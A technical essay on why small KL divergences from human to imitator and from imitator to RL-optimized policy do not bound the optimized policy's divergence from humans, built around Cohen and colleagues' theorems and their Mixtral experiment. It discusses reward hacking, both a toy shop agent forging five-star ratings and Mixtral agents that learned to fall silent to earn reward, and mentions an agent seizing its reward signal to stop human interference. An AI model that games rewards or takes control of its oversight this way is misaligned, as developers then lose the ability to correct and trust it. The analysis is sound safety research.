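# Chaining divergence bounds from human to imitator to optimized policy

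## Why two small KL divergences need not give a third

Many AI systems, including large language models, learn in two stages. First, a model learns to imitate people by training on recorded human actions or human-written texts until it gives high probability to what the people did. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts probability toward those that score well. A reward rarely captures everything the developers want, so they usually add a penalty or a cap that keeps the optimized system statistically close to the imitator. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trace the abilities of language models to this two-stage process in *The Coverage Principle*. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that every cutting-edge language model at the time was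 a reinforcement learner kept close to a purely predictive model in this way.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of resemblance in common use, can be small from A to B and from B to C without being small from A to C. An appealing safety argument needs a measure that rules this out. It reasons that people avoid certain harmful acts, the imitator resembles people, and the optimized system resembles the imitator, so the optimized system should avoid those acts too.

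### The three policies

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text. Suppose a shop wants software to handle complaints. Its staff have answered complaints for years, and their habits, written as probabilities over replies and clicks, form the *trusted policy*, τ. Cohen and colleagues require only that the humans avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, so the staff may still be slow or rude. The shop trains a model on the archive of complaints to get the *imitator*, β. It then rewards the model for every five-star rating, which produces the *optimized policy*, π.

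Let H be the action of opening the rating form and filling in five stars in the customer's name. H earns the full reward every time. The staff never do it, so τ(H) = 0.

Language models fit the same scheme. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe imitation learning as the dominant way to understand language model training, where the text corpus serves as demonstrations of human behavior.

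### Measuring the distance between policies

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is the average under P of the log ratio of the two:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Outcomes with P(x) = 0 contribute nothing to the sum, but a single outcome with P(x) > 0 and Q(x) = 0 makes it infinite. Cohen and colleagues interpret KL(P‖Q) as the evidence an observer can expect to gather for P over Q if P is generating the actions.

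Total variation distance is simpler. It is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1. The Rényi divergences form a family with an adjustable order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, D_α(P‖Q) becomes KL. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the max-divergence D_∞(P‖Q), the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that D_α never decreases as α increases, so the same bound is stricter at a higher order. The squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P − √Q)², is at most KL in either direction. The chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of P/Q under P, minus one, satisfies D_2 = log(1 + χ²).

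Max-divergence is the easiest to interpret for safety. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, explains it in terms of "bad outcomes": if D_∞(P‖Q) is at most ε, then no event is more than e^ε times as likely under P as under Q. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because KL averages the log ratio, and the average can be small even when the ratio is very large for a rare event.

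All of these except total variation and Hellinger distance generally depend on the order of their arguments. Suppose there are only two outcomes, H and not H, and that H has probability 1/2 under P and 1/1000 under Q.

| Measure | P first, Q second | Q first, P second |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) | 5.522 | 0.691 |
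| Max-divergence (nats) | 6.215 | 0.692 |

KL(P‖Q) gives the outcome H, where the ratio is 500 to 1, a weight of one half. KL(Q‖P) gives H a weight of one in a thousand, so H contributes almost nothing to the average. Nearly all of KL(Q‖P) comes from P having moved half its probability away from harmless behavior, which contributes about log 2. If Q(H) falls to zero, KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite while KL(Q‖P) stays near 0.69.

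The two orders therefore have different effects when training a model (the student) to match another distribution (the teacher). According to *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026), minimizing KL(teacher‖student) pushes the student to cover the teacher's full range of responses. Minimizing KL(student‖teacher) lets the student cover only part of that range and discourages responses that are unlikely under the teacher.

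Asymmetry is one obstacle to chaining divergences, but even symmetric divergences can violate the triangle inequality. *Samplers and Extractors for Unbounded Functions* (Agrawal, 2019) states this inequality for a general divergence as D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R). Van Erven and Harremoës show that it fails for the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, the only symmetric member of the family. Suppose P always chooses the first of two outcomes, R always chooses the second, and Q chooses each with probability 1/2. The divergence is log 2 between P and Q and between Q and R, but infinite between P and R. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of KL/2, which gives a separate but looser way to bound the distance from π to τ.

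### What each stage of training controls

Imitation usually works by minimizing the log loss, the average of log(1/β(a)) over the actions a that the humans took. This average splits into two parts:

average under τ of log(1/β) = average under τ of log(1/τ) + KL(τ‖β)

The first part is the entropy of the humans' own behavior, which does not depend on β, so lowering the log loss lowers KL(τ‖β), where the human policy τ is the first argument. Guarantees for imitation take the same form. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and a log-loss imitator by a quantity that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a similar bound on the KL divergence of the expert from the imitator.

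The direction of the divergence follows from the developers having samples from the humans but not the humans' probabilities. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) says that demonstrations let one calculate KL(expert‖policy) but not KL(policy‖expert), which slightly overstates what demonstrations provide. Chen and colleagues point out that even KL(τ‖β) depends on the unknown probabilities τ(a), so samples reveal only the log loss, which exceeds KL(τ‖β) by the unknown entropy of τ. This gap is constant, so it makes no difference to training, but it matters a good deal when certifying that KL(τ‖β) is below some threshold.

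The optimizer is penalized for the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π‖β). It samples actions from π and can look up both π(a) and β(a) for each one. A *KL budget* is an upper limit on this divergence over a whole episode, such as one conversation. KL over the episode equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a small divergence of 0.05 nats per token (a word or a fragment of one) comes to 15 nats over 300 tokens.

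The developers thus hold KL(τ‖β) and KL(π‖β), and want KL(π‖τ). Multiplying and dividing by β inside the logarithm gives an exact relation:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π log( (π/β) · (β/τ) ) = KL(π‖β) + average under π of log(β/τ)

The optimizer's penalty limits the first term. The second term measures how far the imitator overstates the humans' probabilities, with most weight on the actions that π favors. Log loss instead controls the average under τ of log(τ/β), which inverts the ratio and weights actions by τ rather than π.

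Chen and colleagues show that log loss limits how much of the humans' behavior β can severely underrate. For any N of at least e, the share of that behavior to which β gives less than 1/N of its true probability is at most KL(τ‖β)/log(N/e). With KL(τ‖β) = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, the actions that β underrates by more than a factor of 100 make up less than three ten-millionths of what the humans do. So the imitator misses very little, but it can still add actions that the humans never take, because those actions have weight zero in every average under τ. Adding them raises KL(τ‖β) only by taking probability away from real human behavior, and taking a very small amount barely changes the divergence.

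Optimization shifts probability toward high-reward actions, whether or not β overstates their probability relative to τ. If one of the overstated actions has a high reward, π will put weight where log(β/τ) is largest.

### Two small links and a large gap

Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, for any ε > 0, KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite. Suppose the humans τ never take a certain action, and the imitator β takes it with probability ε/2 (or 1/2, if ε exceeds 1). Let the optimized policy π equal β, so that KL(π‖β) = 0. KL(τ‖β) is −log(1 − ε/2), which is below ε. With ε = 0.01, the imitator takes the action once in 200 times and KL(τ‖β) is about 0.005. But π gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under τ, so KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

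The infinite divergence in this proof depends on τ(H) being exactly zero. If τ(H) were 10⁻¹² instead, KL(π‖τ) would drop to about 0.11 nats, even though π would still commit one forbidden act in 200. An infinite divergence is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a policy does. Removing the zero does not make the chain valid, though, because the gap can also be large when every probability is positive.

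It can even be large when imitation runs in the other direction. Suppose developers could train β to make KL(β‖τ) small, with the imitator first. This looks like the natural repair, since KL(β‖τ) is the average under β of log(β/τ) and so has the right ratio inside. Let the probabilities of H be as follows:

- under the humans, τ(H) = 10⁻⁴ · e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻²²¹;
- under the imitator, β(H) = 10⁻⁴;
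- under the optimized policy, π(H) = 0.01.

The imitation link is KL(β‖τ) ≈ 10⁻⁴ × 500 = 0.050 nats. The optimization link is

KL(π‖β) = 0.01 · log 100 + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats.

Yet the average of log(β/τ) under π is 0.01 × 500 = 5.00 nats, and KL(π‖τ) is about 5.04. The optimizer made H a hundred times as likely, so the imitator's error on H counts a hundred times as much in the average. If β(H) is made smaller and the humans' probability of H smaller still, KL(π‖τ) can be made arbitrarily large while the two small divergences stay fixed, so no formula that uses only those two divergences can bound it.

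A log ratio of 500 is ordinary for long texts, since half a nat per token adds up to 500 nats over a thousand tokens, even though it seems absurd for a single click.

Reversed training also requires information that human demonstrators cannot supply. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the teacher reveals the probability it gives to an action, or its full distribution over actions, at each step. A teacher model can do this, but a person cannot report having a one-in-ten-thousand chance of writing a given paragraph. Some of Liu and colleagues' guarantees also assume a bound on D_∞(student‖teacher), the log of the largest ratio of student to teacher probability. Such a bound for β and τ would let us chain the divergence bounds immediately, since log(β/τ) could never exceed it. But the bound is an assumption about the candidate students, and training does not produce it.

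Between KL and max-divergence there is a graded version of the same remedy. Agrawal proves an inequality of triangle type in which one of the two links is a Rényi divergence of order above 1. Applied to the three policies, it gives, for every α > 0,

KL(π‖τ) ≤ (1 + 1/α) · KL(π‖β) + D_{1+α}(β‖τ)

In the reversed case above, α = 1 gives a true but useless bound of about 491 nats. At α = 0.01 the bound is 5.12, close to the actual 5.04, so the inequality is fairly tight when α is well chosen. Its weakness is that it needs a bound on D_{1+α}(β‖τ), which log loss cannot provide. This divergence has the imitator first and an order above 1, and it is infinite whenever β gives any probability to an action that has probability 0 under τ.

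### A million clean records

Suppose the shop's archive holds n = 1,000,000 complaints, with H in none of them. A model that copied observed frequencies would set β(H) = 0. Chen and colleagues show why that is risky under log loss. If people take an action at some small rate p, and the archive holds no more than about 1/p records, there is a substantial chance that the action never appears. The frequency-copying model then assigns zero probability to something people do, and KL(τ‖β) is infinite.

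A cautious learner keeps a little probability in reserve. Laplace's rule of succession does so by adding one imaginary observation of H and one of everything else to the count:

β(H) = (0 + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/1,000,002

This estimate is sensible, because staff who filled in rating forms at a rate of three per million would still produce an archive of this size with no filled-in forms about one time in twenty. The imitation is also very good as measured by KL divergence, since τ(H) = 0 gives KL(τ‖β) = −log(1 − β(H)) ≈ 10⁻⁶ nats.

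Now let the optimizer raise the probability of H to p. The cheapest way is to leave all other actions in their old proportions, and the cost is

KL(π‖β) = p · log(p/β(H)) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − β(H)))

| π(H) | KL(π‖β), nats | D_∞(π‖β), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

A KL divergence of about one nat is enough to raise an action's frequency from about one in a million conversations to one in ten. About 6.2 nats raise it to one in two, and certainty requires 13.8 nats, which is log(1,000,002). The last figure follows from a rule in van Erven and Harremoës that conditioning a distribution Q on an event A gives a distribution whose Rényi divergence from Q is −log Q(A) for every order. Below certainty, the divergence depends on the order, because KL weights the increase in the action's log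 probability by how often π takes the action, while max-divergence counts the full increase however rarely π takes it.

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues ran experiments with budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode. Ten nats is enough to make an event certain if the imitator gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,026, and 20 nats is more than H would need.

More data only slowly increases the KL divergence from β that an optimizer needs to make H likely. If n rises a thousandfold, to a billion clean records, KL(τ‖β) also falls a thousandfold, but the divergence needed to make H certain rises only from 13.8 to 20.7 nats, and the divergence needed for even odds rises only from 6.2 to 9.7. In general, certainty requires log(n + 2) nats, and even odds require about half of log n, minus log 2. A developer who doubles the data can therefore raise the KL limit by only about a third of a nat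 before the same optimizer can again reach even odds. These figures assume that every new record is relevant to the situation at hand. For novel situations, Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the divergence needed for near-optimal reward-seeking that does not depend on the amount of training data.

### What a KL budget does guarantee

These costs also work in the developer's favor, for they limit what an optimizer can do with a given budget. Consider any event H, which may be a single action or "the policy does this at some point in the episode", and write p for π(H) and b for β(H). Suppose an observer learns only whether H happened. Discarding information cannot increase KL, a fact that goes by the name of the data-processing inequality, so the two-outcome divergence is at most the full one:

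KL(π‖β) ≥ p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − b))

Expand the right-hand side into three pieces. The piece p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never lower than −log 2, its value at p = 1/2. The piece (1 − p) log(1/(1 − b)) is never negative and can go. What remains is p log(1/b). Hence KL(π‖β) ≥ p log(1/b) − log 2, or

π(H) ≤ ( KL(π‖β) + ln 2 ) / ln( 1/β(H) )

In the running example, the denominator is 13.8. A budget of 6.2 nats gives a bound of one half, which is exactly the maximum the optimizer can reach. A budget of 1.06 nats gives a bound of 0.127, while the actual maximum is 0.1.

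The formula gives a loose bound when the budget is small. At a budget of zero, π must equal β and take H once in a million times, but the constant ln 2 makes the formula's bound on π(H) 5 percent. A developer who wants to keep π(H) below 1 percent should instead solve the two-outcome inequality numerically, which gives a maximum budget of 0.08 nats at a million records and 0.15 at a billion. These limits apply to the whole episode and leave very little room for the useful changes the optimization was meant to produce.

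The bound does not depend on τ(H), the humans' probability of H. If developers could hold π close to τ, any finite bound on KL(π‖τ) would force π(H) to be exactly zero, since a positive value would make the divergence infinite. With the imitator as the reference, the limit on π(H) depends instead on β(H), which is small but positive because a million records were not enough to rule H out.

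## A KL budget around a Bayesian imitator

A million clean records keep β(H) near one in a million only while new complaints resemble the old ones. Eventually a different kind arrives, such as the first complaint about a product that the shop launched after the archive closed. The records then offer little guidance, so a careful imitator has to spread its probability over many possible responses, including some the staff would never give. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer can exploit this spread. In a new situation, it can pursue nearly maximal reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that hardly increases with more training data.

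### Many hypotheses about the same humans

A Bayesian imitator works from a list of hypotheses about the humans. Each hypothesis ν is itself a policy, which gives every possible action a probability after every possible history. It starts with a prior weight w(ν), and the weights of all the hypotheses add up to 1. Each recorded action multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, after which the imitator rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. Its own prediction is the weighted average, or mixture:

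β(a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(a)

Laplace's rule is a small example. Its hypotheses are the possible constant rates of H, equally weighted in the prior. After a million records without H, the posterior mean rate is 1/1,000,002.

No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms. For every hypothesis ν on the list, and every sequence of future actions a,

β(a) ≥ w(ν) · ν(a), and therefore log( ν(a)/β(a) ) ≤ log( 1/w(ν) )

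If the true human policy τ is on the list, averaging the second inequality under τ shows that KL(τ‖β), summed over the whole future, is at most log(1/w(τ)). If w(τ) is one in a thousand, this total is at most 6.9 nats, however long the imitator runs.

But the inequality holds even if ν is false. If a false hypothesis still has weight w, an optimizer can behave exactly as that hypothesis predicts while keeping its KL divergence from the mixture to at most log(1/w) nats. The optimizer can do this for any hypothesis the data have not ruled out, so the property that makes the mixture a good imitator also makes it a weak constraint.

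### A prior that favors short programs

The amount of KL divergence depends on the prior. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction from the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the programs that can generate a next symbol, with or without random choices. A program of ℓ bits gets prior weight 2^−ℓ, and the weights add up to 1 because no program in the language is the beginning of another. The length of the shortest program that produces an object x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). A string of a billion ones has low complexity, while a billion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a billion bits. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, since some programs run forever and no general method can identify them in advance.

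Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's whole lifetime as a single episode and limit its total divergence:

KL(π‖β) = max over observations of Σ π(a) · log( π(a)/β(a) )

Here a runs over all sequences of actions from the present to a final time m. Because of the maximum, the limit holds whatever the customers write. KL adds up over time, so an optimizer that copies β exactly for several years still has its full budget afterward.

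### The proof of Theorem 1

Let U be a utility function, which gives each complete history a score between 0 and 1. In the main application it adds up the rewards. Let E be an event that happens for the first time at some moment after training, and let v be any number below the best expected utility available from then on. Theorem 1 states that some policy π_v has expected utility above v and a small divergence from the imitator. In nats, the proof gives

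KL(π_v‖β) ≤ Δ · ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K( v · β(history) ) + d

The term β(history) is the probability the mixture assigns to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, and is the same for every event, utility function and horizon. The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound in nats.

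1. Write a program for π_v. It searches for better and better policies and stops at the first whose expected utility exceeds v. The program can approximate these utilities from below only after multiplying them by β(history), so it needs the product v · β(history) as its stopping point.
2. Take any hypothesis ν about the humans and build a twin, ν′. The twin acts as ν does until E happens, and follows π_v afterward. Its program is at most Δ bits longer than the program for ν.
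3. By the length rule, the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.
4. Until E happens, ν and ν′ give the same probability to every action, so each record multiplies both weights by the same factor. When E arrives, the ratio between them is still at least 2^−Δ.
5. Do this for every hypothesis at once. The original weights add up to 1, so the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total. After E they all follow π_v. Hence β(a) ≥ 2^−Δ · π_v(a) for every future sequence of actions a.
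6. Taking logarithms, log(π_v(a)/β(a)) is at most Δ · ln 2 for every sequence, and so is its average under π_v.

In the shop, let E be the first complaint about the new product. For every hypothesis about how the staff handle complaints, the mixture contains a variant in which they behave the same way until E and then start filling in five stars. Both fit every record in the archive equally well. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to specify, the variants together hold 1/1,048,576 of the total weight, and the optimizer can make H certain after E using 13.9 nats of its KL budget. Making H certain in a familiar situation takes almost the same amount, 13.8 nats, when the archive has a million records. With a billion records, the familiar situation requires 20.7 nats, while the requirement after E stays at 13.9.

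A budget of 20 nats corresponds to a clause of about 29 bits, and hardly any programming language could express a planning algorithm in so few. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. (A crude action such as H needs no planning, so its clause could be much shorter.) Theorem 1 therefore does not show that a cap of 20 nats on a short conversation fails. The theorem matters because its bound does not depend on the horizon m or the number of training records. A budget that grows with the length of deployment will eventually exceed any fixed Δ · ln 2, and better imitation of past behavior will not prevent this.

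Replacing KL with a stricter Rényi divergence would not remove the problem either. Step 5 bounds the ratio for every sequence, so the max-divergence D_∞(π_v‖β) is also at most Δ · ln 2, and Rényi divergences of lower order are no larger. Cohen and colleagues show that capping total variation distance would be even worse. Their remedy is to change the imitator so that it asks for help when it is uncertain.

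Theorem 1 shows only that a near-optimal policy can have a small KL divergence from the imitator, so getting from high reward to harm requires a separate assumption. Cohen and colleagues argue that the surest way to keep reward near its maximum permanently may be to take control of the reward signal and prevent humans from interfering, and they assume the agent can recognize this. The theorem would give no reason to expect harm if honest work earned just as much reward.

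### How slowly the safe budget grows

More data can raise the KL bound only by raising K(E). As the archive grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the events that have never happened become harder to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the elapsed time, the logarithm of that logarithm, and so on.

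The proof uses the event "the time is now T", which is unprecedented when it happens and has complexity K(T) up to a constant. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so however late it is, there is always a later T that is simple to describe. A 1970 theorem of Zvonkin and Levin gives the upper bound on how fast the complexity of the simplest such T can grow.

Suppose the shop numbers its complaints. Number 2^20 (1,048,576) comes soon after the millionth complaint, and number 2^30 (1,073,741,824) soon after the billionth. The exponents 20 and 30 both take five binary digits, so the clause "from complaint number 2^20 on" is about as long as "from complaint number 2^30 on". A thousandfold increase in data therefore adds almost nothing to the number of nats this switch requires, whereas it added 6.9 nats under Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule learns faster because it assumes that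 the staff's rate of H never changes, which excludes all the twins from the start.

Proposition 2 does not limit how long the agent must wait for its simple event, and a moment with a very short description may come long after the shop has closed. The powers-of-two example shows that the wait can be short, but it requires an imitator that has the serial number as input. A language model that receives each complaint without its number cannot switch at number 2^20. For such a model, E has to appear in the text, for example as a new product name or a date later than any in the training data.

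### Mixtral learns to say nothing

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art. The untuned model served as the imitator β and also played the student in a conversation with the agent under training, which played the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

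Developers usually penalize each nat of divergence by a fixed coefficient. The team found this coefficient hard to tune. When it was low, the agent ignored the penalty once it had discovered a high-reward strategy, and when it was high, the agent never learned one. They therefore built the budget into the network. Before each token, the network outputs the share of the remaining budget to use. The software then mixes the agent's preferred distribution with β in the proportion that uses this amount, or comes as close as possible. Once the agent produces a token a, the software subtracts log(π(a)/β(a)) from the remaining budget.

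The team trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. This is reasonable in a study of strong optimization, but it leaves only three agents at each budget.

The teachers became silent because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns fit more rewards into 256 tokens. Agents with a KL budget of 20 nats used much of it in the first few turns to establish the pattern. After that, β itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, which again added divergence only once. A 10-nat budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but agents with that budget used nearly all of it to move toward the same pattern,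 with moderate success.

The team then doubled the episode to 512 tokens, kept the total budgets fixed and trained further, which halved the teacher's average divergence per token from the base model. Even so, empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget, because more of the conversation now came after the switch.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, compared pairs of transcripts without human judges. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

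| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% v. 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% v. 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% v. 85.7% (±4.0) |

The 95 percent confidence intervals are about as wide as expected from 300 independent comparisons per row. They cover uncertainty about these particular agents but not variation between training runs.

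Cohen and colleagues could not measure KL(π‖τ), the silent teacher's divergence from the humans, so they estimated it. A policy that always does something the humans do less than once in 22,026 conversations diverges from them by more than 10 nats, since e^10 is about 22,026. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected as training data would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the divergence from the humans probably exceeds 10 nats, while the divergence from β does not.

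This is a judgment about the data, since nobody counted the silent teachers, and it also depends on how reliably the agent stays silent. If π follows the pattern in 90 percent of episodes, the two-outcome inequality gives more than 10 nats only when the human rate is below about 1 in 96,000. At 50 percent, the human rate would have to be below about 1 in two billion. The agents with 10 nats only partly succeeded, so for them the human rate would have to be lower than 1 in 22,026. Other differences between the agent and humans would add to the divergence, and the conclusion may well be right, but the argument is much less secure than the measured cap on KL(π‖β).

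### From ideal induction to a trained network

Cohen and colleagues' full argument has four parts. An imitator must give some probability to actions the humans would never take; an optimizer can amplify that probability; nearly optimal policies have short programs; and a good imitator gives particular weight to simple behavior in new situations. The Mixtral agents illustrate all of these except the claim about nearly optimal policies. Silence is simple and probably maximizes this reward, but that is not why it is simple. A different classifier might have favored long, intricate flattery. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

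The experiment also lacked anything like the event E. The teacher was in an ordinary conversation and broke the pattern by its own actions. So the result shows that an optimizer can adopt a simple, unhuman pattern while diverging from a real language model by 10 or 20 nats. It does not test whether the divergence needed stays fixed as training data accumulates, which is the more alarming claim in Theorem 1.

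A trained network has no explicit list of programs, but Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Theorem 1 requires considerably more than a rough preference, because every hypothesis must have a twin that switches after E, with a weight that the proof can bound from below. A trained network might assign such switches far less probability than 2^−Δ, or more, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Cohen and colleagues argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should cause concern about systems that reason more and more carefully. That seems a fair reason to doubt that better imitation alone will solve the problem, but it provides no number for any actual model.

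Cohen and colleagues published the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. There seems to be no published replication of the Mixtral experiment. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, which could affect this result in either direction. A better imitator might predict a talkative teacher with more confidence, while a better optimizer might find patterns that use less of the KL budget or do more damage.

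### Total KL and KL per token

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token. More recent measurements show how different the two can look. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measures how far a model diverges from its reference during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning loop. The average over eight runs rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token and then leveled off at 0.082, which the paper describes as mild drift.

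At 0.082 nats per token, the divergence adds up to 21 nats over 256 tokens, slightly more than the larger Mixtral budget. It takes 169 tokens to reach the 13.8 nats that make H certain in the shop, and about 8,500 to reach the 693 nats of a switch that takes 1,000 bits to describe. These totals are rough, because the measurement used a fixed set of correct answers to one task instead of the model's own output. A small divergence per token therefore cannot rule out H, though the model may have done nothing harmful, since the divergence could come from changes of style.

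Per-token averages also don't show where the changes occur. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. More than 83 percent of token positions showed almost no change in a model trained with few restrictions, and more than 98 percent in a more tightly constrained one. Changes were largest on average near the beginning of a response, much as most of the silent teachers' divergence came in the first few turns. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds log 2, so the results do not convert into a KL budget.

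Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it generated text gradually raised accuracy to the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices erased the improvement. Training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

This last finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose filling in the rating form takes six consecutive choices, and the imitator makes each with probability 1/10 given the previous ones. H then has probability one in a million, although no single choice is unusual. Making all six choices certain adds 2.3 nats of divergence per choice, or 13.8 in total. Over a 1,000-token response, that averages 0.014 nats per token, about a sixth of the drift in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*.

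#### What a penalty in the code actually limits

Penalizing each token separately affects training differently from penalizing the total, because an early token influences every context that follows. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the gradient of the total penalizes each token for all the divergence that comes after it, whereas a token-level penalty counts only the token's own divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) likewise shows that token-level losses yield at best part of the gradient of the total. A correct gradient keeps the total down more efficiently, but it does not remove the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe, because it also favors strategies like the teacher's silence, in which an opening with high divergence leads to little divergence afterward.

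Some common implementations even limit the wrong divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two formulas that developers use to estimate KL(π‖β) from sampled tokens, log(π/β) and r − 1 − log r, where r = β/π. The second has the same average as the first and is usually less noisy. Developers can subtract either formula from the reward or add it directly to the training loss. Of the four combinations, only subtracting log(π/β) from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding log(π/β) to the loss produces a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. In the paper's experiments on mathematical problems, setups with correct gradients produced better models, including on subjects outside the training task.

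The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adds r − 1 − log r to the loss. The average gradient of this term, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* proves, is that of KL(β‖π) at each token, with the imitator first. For a rare action the reversal is serious. Treat H as a single token with β(H) at one in a million:

| π(H) | KL(π‖β), nats | KL(β‖π), nats |
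|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 13.6 | 4.6 |

As before, the KL divergence with the imitator as its first argument hardly depends on how rare H was. The same paper found that different estimators produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference, and suggested that the two argument orders nearly coincide in that case. This may be true of average performance on mathematics problems, but the first row of the table shows that it is not true of H, even when both divergences are below 0.1 nats.

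Newer methods account for whole sequences. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) shows that the classical bounds on the error of a policy update grow with the square of the sequence length and become useless for long responses. It also shows that clipping each token separately, as standard algorithms do, cannot control the largest divergence in a sequence, so its method excludes an entire sequence from the update if it diverges too much. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights the limit by a token's position and adds a running divergence budget for the text so far. However, both methods measure divergence from the policy that generated the latest training samples. That policy changes during training, so neither method by itself caps the total divergence from β.

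#### A budget that developers may no longer set

No single KL value, in nats, marks where optimization becomes unsafe for every model, so a developer cannot assume that a limit that worked for one model will work for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their reference models without immediately collapsing. At similar divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimization, meaning that its measured reward rose while its answers got worse.

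Many developers now set no KL limit. In early work on tuning language models with human feedback, researchers chose a target KL and adjusted the penalty automatically to stay near it. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that by 2026 the penalty toward a reference model was disappearing from recipes for agents that use tools. He says the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning and that Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models without one. In his own team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team left it out of the final recipe. Lambert also says that automatically checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. Cohen and colleagues' description of every cutting-edge model as KL-regularized to a predictive one therefore does not fit current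 practice, whether or not it was accurate in 2024.

Without a cap on KL(π‖β), there is no budget from which to bound π(H). Reinforcement learning may still keep π fairly close to β by itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. These models moved less from their starting points than models trained on supplied answers, and retained more of their earlier abilities. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, training on a model's own samples leads to the policy closest to the original among those that solve the task. Their experiments measure KL(β‖π), which is nearly insensitive to H, so the theoretical result is more useful here than the measurements.

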